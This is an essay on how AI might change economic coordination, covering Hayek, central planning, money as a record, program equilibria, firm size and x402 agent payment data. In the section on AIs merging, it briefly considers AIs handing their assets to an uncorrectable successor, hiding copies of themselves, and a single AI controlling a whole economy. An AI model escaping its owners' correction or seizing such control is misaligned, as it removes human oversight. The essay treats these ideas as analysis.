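Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, modelled part of Hayek's argument to study how transformative AI would affect it. Their simplest version has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. They ask who should own the cafés.

Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. The model has three stages:

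1. The parties agree who will own each café.
2. Each party puts in effort that no contract can specify. A manager might learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, for example.
3. The cafés earn money, and the parties divide it.

The parties divide the money using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it would add if they all arrived in a random order. A manager arrives last a third of the time, and between headquarters and the other manager a sixth of the time, with headquarters first. In the other half of cases, the manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what that manager could earn alone.

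Let *v* be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies *v* by *λ*. If the manager owns a café, the same effort is worth *αv* to the manager working alone, where *α* is between 0 and 1. The case in which everybody has arrived is the same under both arrangements, so it drops out of the comparison. A manager's reward for extra effort is then

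*λv*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés

*v*/6 + *αv*/2 if the managers own them

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better if it also gives the managers a larger reward, which happens when

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

If managers could get 20% of the value of their effort alone (*α* = 0.2), central ownership would be better when coordination made their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable (*λ* > 1.6). It can also be better at a lower *λ* if the effort of headquarters matters enough.

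Hayek's argument applies when a café is useless without its manager's knowledge and the manager can't pass that knowledge on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café until the second manager joins, so *λ* disappears from the comparison. The managers work harder if they own the cafés, and headquarters works just as hard either way, so local ownership is always better in this case.

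AI changes this by making the knowledge transferable. It can extract skilled workers' methods from recordings of their work and find patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper would notice. If headquarters can acquire the manager's knowledge along with the café, the earlier condition applies again and central ownership may be better.

AI also lets headquarters deal with more information. Suppose there are *N* cafés but headquarters can coordinate only *K* of them. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

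*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and *α* at 0.2, *λ* has to be above 2.41 if headquarters can coordinate 50 of them, but only above 1.20 if it can coordinate all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early signs of all three in the history of information technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected all its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of retail sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8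 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger, mostly in sales rather than employees.

This evidence fits the model, but it comes almost entirely from before modern AI. Retail chains also grew because they could buy in bulk and because investors bought up small competitors. Even a larger Walmart still has to buy and sell at market prices. The model describes when a firm should own its branches if the rest of the economy stays as it is, so it doesn't cover an economy with only one firm.

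### How AI could move decisions outwards

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, agrees that AI could centralise decisions but thinks it could easily decentralise them instead. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, he points out that a lot of tacit knowledge sits at headquarters. In a café chain, headquarters knows about marketing and supply chains, while local managers often follow a manual. If AI makes headquarters' skills available to anyone, a manager might leave the chain and open an independent café.

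Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility but reply that central ownership will still be attractive where coordination is valuable and managers can do little alone. Goldfarb argues, in part, that AI will let people do more alone. He cites an experiment on developing new products in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. In the model, AI would raise *α*. If *α* rose from 0.2 to 0.8, coordination would have to multiply the value of a manager's effort by more than 3.4, rather than 1.6, to guarantee that central ownership was better.

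Coordination doesn't always need a common owner. Goldfarb cites Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provide payments, logistics and data to huge numbers of small sellers, who still decide what to sell. The platforms gain power over the sellers, though, and Acemoglu worries that a few companies will control the AI models from which most people get their information.

Goldfarb expects the best AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, especially if several companies compete or regulators permit open models. If one company kept the best models for itself, the case for decentralisation would be much weaker.

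He also has "quibbles" about using a model of decision rights in a firm to draw conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He says one could use the same logic to predict a new era of small entrepreneurs. His objection seems fair. The model shows what would make centralisation efficient, but nobody has measured *λ* or *α* for an economy run by AI.

### AI also makes the economy harder to plan

A planner with modern computers could probably plan the Soviet economy of 1960 much better than Soviet officials did, but the economy it would have to plan would also contain modern computers. Machines help the planner foresee more possibilities, but they also increase the number it has to consider. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

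Their formula illustrates this. With 100 cafés, a headquarters that could coordinate 50, and *α* at 0.2, *λ* had to be above 2.41. If AI doubles the number that headquarters can coordinate but the chain also grows to 200 cafés, *λ* still has to be above 2.40. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether the planner's capacity grows faster than the economy.

New products could make the economy more complicated very quickly. Among 1,000 goods there are about 500,000 pairs in which one good might affect the other, and among 10,000 goods there are about 50 million. A planner whose capacity grew tenfold would fall behind if it had to consider every pair. In practice it could ignore most of them, since a typical good has few direct inputs and a change in the price of violins hardly affects cement. So the red queen argument doesn't prove that planning would fail, but it does mean that faster computers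 alone don't give the planner an advantage.

People and firms also change their behaviour in response to a plan. An essay from the Cosmos Institute argues that a planner can never measure a fixed economy, because its plans alter the expectations that shape the economy. If a planner announced that it would build a port in a town, people would move there before construction started. Governments and large companies already face this difficulty and cope by revising their plans. One reader replied that the essay's arguments rule out a completely planned economy but not one far more centralised than today's.

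Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to remain local even if machines make every decision. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Unforeseen events will still occur, and the nearest machine may need the authority to respond. They think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy as communication and AI improve.

A central planner could also delegate local decisions by sending shadow prices to millions of its own machines and letting each decide how to use the resources around it. This would be much like the system Hayek described, except that all the machines would serve one owner. They would need up-to-date prices and a way to report when something became scarcer, but they wouldn't need to earn or own anything.

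### A simulated contest between a planner and two markets

In June 2026, Fernández Salguero published a simulation comparing a planner with two markets. Each simulated economy has 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner receives demand data with an average error of about 3%, calculates what every sector must produce, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, prices rise where demand exceeds supply, and firms adjust their output over ten rounds. The "meta-market" works similarly but has smoother prices and larger reserves.

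A separate program gives each system a loss score that combines eleven problems, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution. Lower scores are better. In ten simulated economies, the planner had an average loss of 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the meta-market. The planner also had the lowest loss in five further economies and in another hundred that Fernández Salguero generated later. A search found no conditions in which the planner would lose, but it took only eighteen steps for each type of economy.

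Fernández Salguero says that these results don't show planning to be better in practice. The program assigns firms to sectors at random and doesn't let them switch sectors or let new firms enter. In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors (40.7%) have no firm at all. That is close to what chance predicts, since placing 140 firms at random among 150 sectors leaves about 59 empty on average. In a real market, the high prices in an empty sector would attract a supplier. The planner doesn't face this problem because the program lets it produce in every sector.

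He lists other advantages that the program gives the planner:

- The planner knows which goods go into making which others. The firms don't use this information, and they don't have to buy inputs from one another.
- The planner receives an average of the hidden local information in each region, which is just what Hayek said a central authority would find hard to get.
- The planner tries to meet at least 94% of the demand for essential goods, and unmet essential demand is part of the score. The markets have no such rule.
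- The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero, whatever it does.

The scoring also counts total output as what people receive. In the earlier example with energy and chips, it would count all 100 units of energy as available to people, even though 15 went into making chips. However, letting firms produce without buying inputs helps the markets, so not every flaw favours the planner.

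The test is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI planner could replace market prices. The hundred extra economies don't help, because each has the same flaws. Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer version in which the planner and the firms face the same shortages of inputs, pay for the information they use, and can invest in new sectors. He expects the planner would no longer win every time.

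## Whether AI agents would need money to deal with one another

A single planner can use prices in its calculations without anyone paying them. AI agents under separate control would have to agree on relative prices, such as two hours of compute for a batch of data, and then settle the trade. The buyer could pay in a currency, hand over something useful immediately, or promise to do so later. Whether a currency would help depends on what the agents know about one another's past behavior and whether they can bind themselves to keep their promises.

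### Money as a substitute for a record

The economist Narayana Kocherlakota proved in *Money is memory* that people with full knowledge of one another's past dealings can achieve anything they could achieve with money. He explained the idea more simply in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money* (1998), with an example in which John sells apples to Paul and spends the money on George's bananas.

Without the money, these events are two gifts: John gave Paul apples, and George gave John bananas. The money only let George know that John had done his part. With a record of everything John had ever given and received, George could give him bananas only if John had given apples. Kocherlakota therefore calls money a form of "societal memory". A full record works like a balance sheet on which people's balances rise when they give and fall when they receive. John gives voluntarily because he wants bananas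 later.

Three AI agents could be unable to barter, like Ann, Ben and Cleo. One rents out compute and needs data, another sells data and needs electricity, and the third sells electricity and needs compute. Each lot is worth the same, and the agents meet two at a time. To trade, they can either pass around a single token or keep a shared ledger. The ledger's only rule is that an agent delivers on request unless the requesting agent's balance is already below zero.

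| Who meets | What changes hands | Who then holds the token | Ledger balances (compute, data and electricity agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | Nothing | Compute agent | 0, 0, 0 |
| Compute and data agents | Data | Data agent | −1, +1, 0 |
| Data and electricity agents | Electricity | Electricity agent | −1, 0, +1 |
| Electricity and compute agents | Compute | Compute agent | 0, 0, 0 |

The agents make the same deliveries and face the same penalty for cheating whether they use a token or a ledger. If the compute agent refused to deliver at the last meeting, it would get no more data, because it would have no token to spend or would be stuck at −1 on the ledger.

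The ledger also works when the agents meet in a different order. If the electricity agent meets the compute agent first, it has no token to buy compute with, but on the ledger its balance can go to −1 and it can earn the unit back later.

In the lecture notes *Money Is Memory*, Dentler (2026) calculates how much this can matter, using a model in which many agents of three types meet at random. In a third of its meetings an agent can make what its partner wants, and in another third the partner can make what the agent wants. An agent loses 0.2 by making a good and gains 1 by getting the good it wants. A benefit in the next round counts for 0.7 of the same benefit now. Half the agents start with a token, and no agent can hold more than one.

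An agent with a token can then expect a total benefit of 0.41 over its lifetime, and an agent without one can expect 0.03. With a full record, each agent can expect 0.89, because everyone delivers whenever they can to avoid losing all future supplies. That is four times the average with tokens, because trades happen four times as often. A trade with tokens needs a buyer who has one and a seller who doesn't, which happens in only a quarter of the meetings where an agent wants something.

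The record also works for less patient agents. Trade with tokens breaks down if agents value a benefit in the next round at less than 0.6 of the same benefit now, whereas trade with a record continues down to about 0.43. Some of the record's advantage comes from limiting each agent to one token, which Dentler describes as a simplification. If agents could hold more tokens, fewer buyers would be unable to pay.

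### Whether the record would be good enough

Money is necessary in these models only if people can't commit to repaying and others can't see their past dealings. If a court could make everyone deliver what they owe, or if everyone could see the whole record, money would be unnecessary.

Real records fall between complete and useless. Kocherlakota and Wallace (1996), in *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment*, studied a public record that lags behind events and has a fixed chance of catching up in each round. If that chance is one in ten, the average wait is ten rounds, and someone who cheats has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of still being undiscovered after ten chances to catch up. They found that money is unnecessary if the record is always up to date, and that credit is impossible if it never catches up. In between, the best arrangement generally uses both money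 and credit. Better records would therefore probably reduce the role of money before they ended it.

AI agents could log every deal at almost no cost. They could keep the log jointly, as computers already do with a blockchain, which Dentler calls a partial version of Kocherlakota's perfect history. But a log is useful only if the agents can tell whose history they are reading. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents in markets, that a person banned from a platform can open more accounts. An agent at −1 on the ledger could likewise keep opening new accounts at 0, taking a delivery with each and never making one.

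The traders could deny credit to new accounts, but if no balance could go below zero, the first delivery in the table would never happen. Tokens avoid the risk of giving credit to new accounts, because a new account has no tokens to spend. A ledger that gives credit needs identities that are hard to multiply, such as government IDs or the iris scans that Shahidi and colleagues describe. For AI agents, this probably means recording dealings by owner. An owner also has more reason to protect its reputation than an agent that will be shut down after one job.

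Even a perfect record would have the disadvantage that everyone could read it. Kocherlakota gives the example of a health insurer that sees all of somebody's medical purchases, infers an inherited risk of heart disease and refuses to insure them. The coins in a person's pocket reveal much less. Companies also keep some purchases secret. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the sellers would not raise their prices, and a company whose AI agent is buying chips might not want competitors to know. Cryptography might let an agent prove that its balance is positive without revealing how it earned the balance, but a balance that anyone will accept, whatever its history, is very close to money.

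### Whether agents could bind themselves

Agents that could make unbreakable promises would not need a record. People rely on courts, collateral and reputation to enforce promises to repay. Software could also show its code to the other party. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* suggests that computer systems could be much better than people at showing others how they work and at making promises that depend on what another party does.

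*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how such promises could work. Suppose two agents who have agreed to exchange goods face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can deliver or cheat. If both deliver, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1.

Now suppose each owner submits a program to decide for it, and each program can read the other before deciding. One such program delivers if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. If both owners submit this program, each gets 3. If one owner submits a different program, the other owner's program will cheat, and the owner who switched will get at most 1. Neither owner can gain by changing its program alone, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

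The arrangement is fragile because a harmless change to one program, such as an added comment, would make the other cheat, as Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz and colleagues, had proposed a sturdier method, in which each program delivers if it can prove that the other will deliver to it. The two programs don't have to be identical, and neither ever delivers to a program that cheats. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both will find the proof, rather than each waiting forever for the other.

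Proofs of this kind are hard to find for ordinary software. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to prove how an opponent's program will behave if the opponent could write it in any way. In a 2013 tournament in which programs could read one another's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models can often predict what a program will do without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave several models the code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but the programs came from a public library, and their programmers were not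 trying to mislead a reader.

Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player could split a sum of money with the other or keep it all, and a language model read both players' strategies and decided which choice the first player's strategy implied. The best of the nine strategies was to share with anyone who would share in return. Eight of the nine, including a copy of itself, shared with it. Only the strategy of always sharing shared with the one that always kept everything.

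In this game, the language model always applies the strategy that a player publishes. In a real deal, an agent could publish one program and run another, so the parties would need a computer they both trusted to run the programs. Being readable also has risks. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Kovarik and colleagues found that agents able to simulate one another can cooperate if distrust is the only obstacle, but that simulation can also enable new threats.

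The compute, data and electricity agents could use such programs to trade without a token or a ledger. Each would submit a program that delivers to the next agent in the circle if the other two programs will also deliver. But all three would have to make the deal together. An agent that needs data today and doesn't yet know who will need its compute next month can't name the other parties, so it would find a token or a ledger easier to use.

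### A common unit without a currency

The ledger in the table counts lots, which works only because each lot is worth the same. If one lot of data were worth two lots of compute, the ledger would have to record each lot of data as 2 and each lot of compute as 1. Otherwise the compute agent could settle its debt by delivering half of what it owed. Agents that gave up currency would therefore still need a unit of account.

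AI agents wouldn't have to state prices in a currency. Kocherlakota sees no immediate technological reason why money should be a better unit for prices than some other good, and the agents might choose an hour of compute. But if an agent lends 100 hours of compute and the price of compute halves relative to electricity before the loan is repaid, the repayment will buy only half as much electricity. The agents might therefore prefer a unit whose value changes less. They might also choose dollars, because their owners pay taxes in dollars, even if no dollars changed hands between the agents. English merchants in Jevons's time did much the same when they offset their sales against their purchases.

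Whether such a system has "money" depends partly on how money is defined. Bank deposits are entries in a ledger, and people call them money. The three agents' ledger differs from an ordinary bank account mainly in that an agent can buy before it has sold anything, which a bank overdraft also allows.

### Merging instead of trading

Some writers on AI expect a bigger change, in which AI systems merge into one and so stop trading. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued for this in *trade or merge?* (2008), a mailing list post. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the new company has to spend more on making its staff act in its interest.

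Dai thought AIs could merge without that extra cost. Two of them would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then give it everything they owned. They would need to check its goals only once, while building it. He concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

Suppose one AI cares only about telescopes and another only about orchards. The telescope AI owns 100 plots in a rainy valley, each with room for 1 telescope or 3 orchards. The orchard AI owns 100 plots of desert, each of which can support 3 telescopes or 1 orchard. If they work alone, they end up with 100 telescopes and 100 orchards.

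Now they build an AI that tries to maximise

*wT* + (1 − *w*)*R*

where *T* is the number of telescopes, *R* is the number of orchards and *w* is the weight on telescopes. If *w* is ½, a valley plot is worth 0.5 with a telescope and 1.5 with orchards, and a desert plot is worth 1.5 with telescopes and 0.5 with an orchard. The new AI therefore puts orchards in the valley and telescopes in the desert, and makes 300 of each. It doesn't pay anyone for the land. A telescope in the valley has a shadow price of three orchards, and that is all the AI needs to know.

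The two AIs could have got the same result by swapping their land. Merging is attractive if they expect to make thousands of such deals, each needing its own negotiation and checks.

The two AIs would still have to bargain over *w*. Any weight between ¼ and ¾ gives 300 telescopes and 300 orchards. If *w* is above ¾, the new AI covers the valley with telescopes too, producing 400 telescopes and no orchards. Both AIs would prefer a possible compromise of 350 telescopes and 150 orchards to working alone, but no weight guarantees it, because even at exactly ¾ the new AI is indifferent about what it puts in the valley.

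Changes after the merger could also make it a bad deal for one of the AIs. If an invention makes room for 4 telescopes on each valley plot, a merged AI that weights both goals equally will build 700 telescopes and no orchards. The orchard AI could have had 100 orchards by staying independent. The two AIs could guard against this by guaranteeing a minimum number of orchards, or by having each extra telescope count for less than the one before, but they would have to foresee the problem and agree on the solution.

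AIs that could read each other's code would still have to agree on a bargain. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure if the others worked against it. Here, those outcomes include both 350 telescopes with 150 orchards and 150 telescopes with 350 orchards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies what can happen when the parties don't settle on the same outcome. If each AI submits a program that accepts only its favourite outcome, there will be no deal, and each AI will be left with what it can make alone.

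Dai's plan also requires goals that somebody can write down and check. A neural network has no separate list of goals. Any goals it has may be mixed up with everything else it has learned, and nobody can yet read them out reliably. AIs designed to keep their goals separate and readable might be able to merge and then outcompete the rest, but that assumes such designs are possible without a large loss of ability. Each AI would also have to be sure that the other had handed over everything and hadn't kept a copy of itself with some of the assets.

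AIs that can't merge might instead rewrite their own goals to match. Dai thought they would need a trusted third party to check the result. He noted that the process might stop when only two groups were left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party.

AIs that belong to companies could not merge in this way without their owners' consent. An owner that can correct its AI or shut it down would lose that power if the AI handed everything to a successor that nobody could correct. The companies themselves could merge, but that would be an ordinary merger, subject to competition law.

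*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an online essay, gives a different reason why AIs might not trade. Human specialists trade partly because skills take years to learn. An AI that had mastered contract law could pass on that skill by sharing its weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), "like copying a file". The essay is a reply to the AI policy researcher Seb Krier. It quotes a post in which he argues that most innovations come from cooperation and competition rather than from a single genius. He adds that even a very capable model costs money to run and can process only a limited amount of text at once.

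If AIs could copy skills freely, they would have less reason to trade skilled work. But the telescope and orchard AIs gain from dealing with each other because they own different land, and they would gain just as much if their skills were identical. Two companies can also run copies of the same model, and each copy will negotiate for its own company.

### Markets designed for programs

The idea that programs should trade with one another is older than modern AI. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that programs charge for their services, pay rent for memory and bid for processor time. They argued, much as Hayek did for markets, that prices can combine many local decisions into behaviour that works well for the whole system.

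*Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988) describes auctions for processor time. If a program that steers a robot arm bids 8 for the next second and a backup program bids 1, the robot arm's program goes first. The backup program can wait until the middle of the night, when a bid of 1 may be enough. The bids set the order, so nobody has to rank every program against every other.

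Charging programs rent for memory would also help owners clear out useless ones. Two programs on different owners' computers might keep using each other long after anyone else had stopped using either, and neither owner could easily tell that both were useless. If the programs had to pay rent, they could charge each other but would have no outside income, so they would run out of money and the computers could delete them.

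Programs need budgets in such a system, because otherwise each could mark its job as the most urgent. If they all have the same owner, play money is enough, as it was for the Wharton students who bid for courses. If they have different owners, a seller will require payment in something its owner can use elsewhere, or credit on a ledger that it trusts.

Most computers still allocate processor time by fixed rules instead of auctions. This does not show that machine markets can't work, because giving orders may take fewer resources than running a market when one owner controls all the programs.

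### Larger markets or larger firms

Ronald Coase used the same reasoning in 1937 to explain why firms exist. Buying in a market has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the deal. A manager can avoid many of them by telling an employee to do the work, but managing people is costly too. Firms therefore tend to grow until organising one more task inside would cost as much as buying it from somebody else.

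Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents may make it very cheap to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them. An agent could compare thousands of suppliers, negotiate with many of them at once and start months before its owner needed anything. People would make deals that are not worth the trouble today. The chapter's title refers to transaction costs falling so far that markets change completely, although the chapter leaves superintelligence aside.

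AI agents can create new problems by making deals easier to arrange. If they apply for thousands of jobs, employers will struggle to find the right candidate among the applications. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for things that used to be free, such as posting a message. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents that collect their pages. AI agents might therefore make more payments than people do now, most of them tiny.

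AI could make management cheaper too, so markets will not necessarily replace firms. Suppose a company needs a design. Its own staff can do the work for £100, plus £20 for managing them. An outside supplier can do it for £90, plus £30 for dealing with the supplier, so both options cost £120.

| | Cost of managing | Cost of dealing | Total in-house | Total from supplier | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
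| Before AI | £20 | £30 | £120 | £120 | Neither |
| AI mainly makes dealing cheaper | £15 | £5 | £115 | £95 | Supplier |
| AI mainly makes managing cheaper | £2 | £25 | £102 | £115 | In-house |
| Both costs vanish | £0 | £0 | £100 | £90 | Supplier |

If both costs disappear, whoever can do the work most cheaply gets it. But if the company and the supplier use the same AI model, the supplier's £10 advantage may disappear too, and then it makes no difference who does the work.

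In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argued that AI would greatly reduce management costs. He thought companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. A company with ten times as many workers has about a hundred times as many pairs of workers who might want different things. If every worker were an AI that shared the chief executive's aims, there would be almost no shirking or office politics, and far less need for supervision. Such a company could keep growing long after a human one would have stopped. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control everything. He thought some countries might put their whole economy under a single AI to outcompete the others.

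This argument covers only the costs that come from conflicting aims. A giant company of loyal AIs would still need to find out what people want and which inventions to try, problems that Hayek and Acemoglu raised about central planning. The same AIs could also make it much cheaper for small companies to deal with one another. Dai gives a good reason to expect the costs of running a large company to fall, and Shahidi and colleagues give a good reason to expect the costs of trading between companies to fall, but nobody knows which will fall further.

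The answer affects how much AI agents would still need money, because departments of one company don't have to pay each other. If Dai were right and the world ended up with two economies, each under a single AI, those two might still trade. They would hardly need a currency, since each could keep a record of what the other owed, but neither could turn to a court if the other refused to pay.

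## What AI agents pay with in 2026

Present AI agents are a long way from running whole economies. They buy things for people and companies, and they pay in human currencies.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes two kinds of purchase. An agent that books someone's flight makes an ordinary online purchase, for which a bank card works well. Other agents buy things that only software uses, such as a database query or a little computing time, usually for well under a dollar. Most of the evidence concerns these small purchases, because many of them go through public blockchains, where anyone can count them.

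### How an x402 payment works

AI agents make nearly all their small purchases in stablecoins, which Transparency International U.S. (2026) describes as digital assets designed to hold a steady value, often by following a currency such as the US dollar. The main one is USDC, issued by the American company Circle. Circle aims to keep each unit worth one dollar, so an agent with 10 USDC can spend about $10.

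Agents often send stablecoins through x402, a set of rules for payments that the crypto company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from the numbered codes that web servers send with their replies, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist. In 1997 the engineers who wrote the web's standards reserved code 402 for "Payment Required", but websites hardly used it. An x402 payment has five steps:

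1. An agent asks a server for something, such as the latest price of a share.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, and the address and currency for payment.
3. The agent's software signs an authorisation to transfer that amount and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A third party, the facilitator, checks the authorisation and records the transfer on a blockchain. The facilitator also pays the blockchain's fee.
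5. The server sends the share price.

A developer puts money in the agent's wallet beforehand and doesn't approve each purchase. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller either. This fits Kocherlakota's explanation of money, because a seller who gets paid at once doesn't need to know the buyer's history.

Cards are poorly suited to very small purchases because of their fees. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, puts the minimum card fee at about 30 cents, so a 3-cent search would cost about 33 cents by card. A monthly bill would spread the fee over many searches, but the seller would have to open an account for the buyer and trust it to pay.

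### What 138 million payments bought

The best-known count comes from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, had carried only about 1,500 x402 payments by mid-2025. The running total had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% of these payments were for less than 10 cents.

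FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) ("After 138 million on-chain payments, what are AI agents actually buying?") summarises Chainalysis's findings on these purchases. The largest category was the use of AI models. An agent might pay 2 cents for another company's model to answer a question, or 8 cents for it to write code. Data and searches came next, and agents also paid for security checks on software.

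American wallets made 88.1% of the payments for AI models, and Chinese wallets made 0.1%. Chainalysis attributes the gap partly to the free Chinese models that developers in China can use instead. Chinese wallets made about 90% of the payments for security checks, mostly through a single service.

Developers also began to use new wallets much sooner. In late 2025 the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit, but by the third quarter of 2026 the gap was only 18 minutes. About 90% of active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. To Grigera Naón, this suggests that developers are paying for continuing work instead of one-off experiments. Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, expects the growth to be exponential.

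Most payments are tiny, but most of the money moves in larger ones. Payments above $1 carried 95% of the value, according to Chainalysis figures (Roy, *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*). For example, an agent that makes 95 payments of 1 cent and 5 payments of $5 spends $25.95, and the five large payments make up 96% of that total. Its average payment is 26 cents, although it never pays that amount.

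### How many payments came from AI agents

TRM Labs, another firm that analyses blockchains, counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025 (Hodge, 2026, *Who's Actually Paying?*). They were worth $52.7 million in total, an average of about 26 cents each.

An x402 payment doesn't have to come from an AI agent. Anyone can write a short script that follows the same five steps, and the blockchain will record its payments in the same way. Hodge therefore removed three kinds of payment that were unlikely to be real commerce:

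- payments from an address to itself
- bulk payments from only one or two payers
- payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers

This left $25.62 million, about half the total. Hodge then applied two tests for AI agents. The looser test accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required the payer to keep this up for months, and either appear in a public register of agents or buy from more than one seller.

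Roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million passed, which is 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining money and at most 3.6% of the original $52.7 million. Hodge estimates that agents were moving only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026.

The true share could be higher, because both tests require the payments to vary. An agent that bought the same weather forecast every morning for 2 cents would look like a script. Hodge acknowledges that many agents today may do a single job and pay a single service.

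The Chainalysis and TRM figures don't contradict each other, because Chainalysis counted payments on one blockchain, while TRM counted them on three and then tried to work out which came from agents. A raw count doesn't identify agents' payments, and it may even include payments unrelated to x402, since *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) shows that the blockchain records the transfer but not the web request behind it. The paper therefore treats its own count as an upper limit.

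### Payments that went in circles

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains where most of the payments on Base came from. The researchers traced the money before and after each of 136.7 million payments, which were made between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026 and worth $44.1 million in total.

The researchers classified 21% of the payments as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a group of wallets and never left. Another 64% went between wallets in the same group. The researchers identified these groups mainly by finding wallets that had been funded by the same source. Only 15% of the payments went to somebody outside the payer's group or came from a wallet in no known group.

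In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in two weeks, or roughly 20 times a second, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. In another case, an operator funded 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to the operator's main address. That address took in $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the original source. The payments averaged 1.3 cents, within the 1 to 10 cent range that FintecDaily gives as the most common for x402.

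Inflating the count is cheap. The second operator's wallets lost $6,917 in total, because the money came back and the facilitator paid the blockchain's fees. Ling and colleagues estimate those fees at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or a quarter of a cent each. An operator can benefit from a high count, since public websites rank services by number of payments and the promoters of some crypto tokens cite these counts.

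On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and the number of payments then had its largest lasting fall. Some big groups of wallets were also shutting down that month, so the fee may not have been the only cause. The law firm Clifford Chance also noted the fall in its July briefing, *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), and asked whether incentives had produced the early numbers.

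A running total doesn't show this history because it never goes down. About 107 million of the 136.7 million payments took place in November and December 2025, an average of 1.8 million a day, compared with about 145,500 a day in the following six months. The number of different payers was already falling during the boom, from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December.

Ling and colleagues don't say that every payment within a group was fake. A company that holds wallets for its customers' agents might fund them all from one account, and the payments could be for real work. Payments to outsiders, meanwhile, may not be genuine purchases. The researchers conclude only that independent demand was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments that demonstrably reached services in Coinbase's public catalogue from payers with no known link to those services.

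Other estimates that exclude artificial payments are also modest. Visa and the data firm Artemis found $15.0 million of x402 payments up to April 2026 after excluding the tests and self-dealing they could identify. They still counted 109.6 million payments, while Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million on Base that went outside a known group. Part of the difference is that the Visa figures also cover other blockchains. The estimates of total value are closer to each other than the estimates of the number of payments, and total value is better evidence of how much anyone is buying.

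This also weakens the evidence from wallet behavior. If an operator funds hundreds of scripts automatically, the scripts' wallets will also start spending within minutes and receive regular deposits. The 18-minute figure shows that people have automated their wallets, but not that AI agents are deciding what to buy.

### Whether the agents trade with one another

The agents in the earlier example, which deal in compute, data and electricity, each buy and sell. If many AI agents traded like this, payments would run in both directions and pass through long chains of agents.

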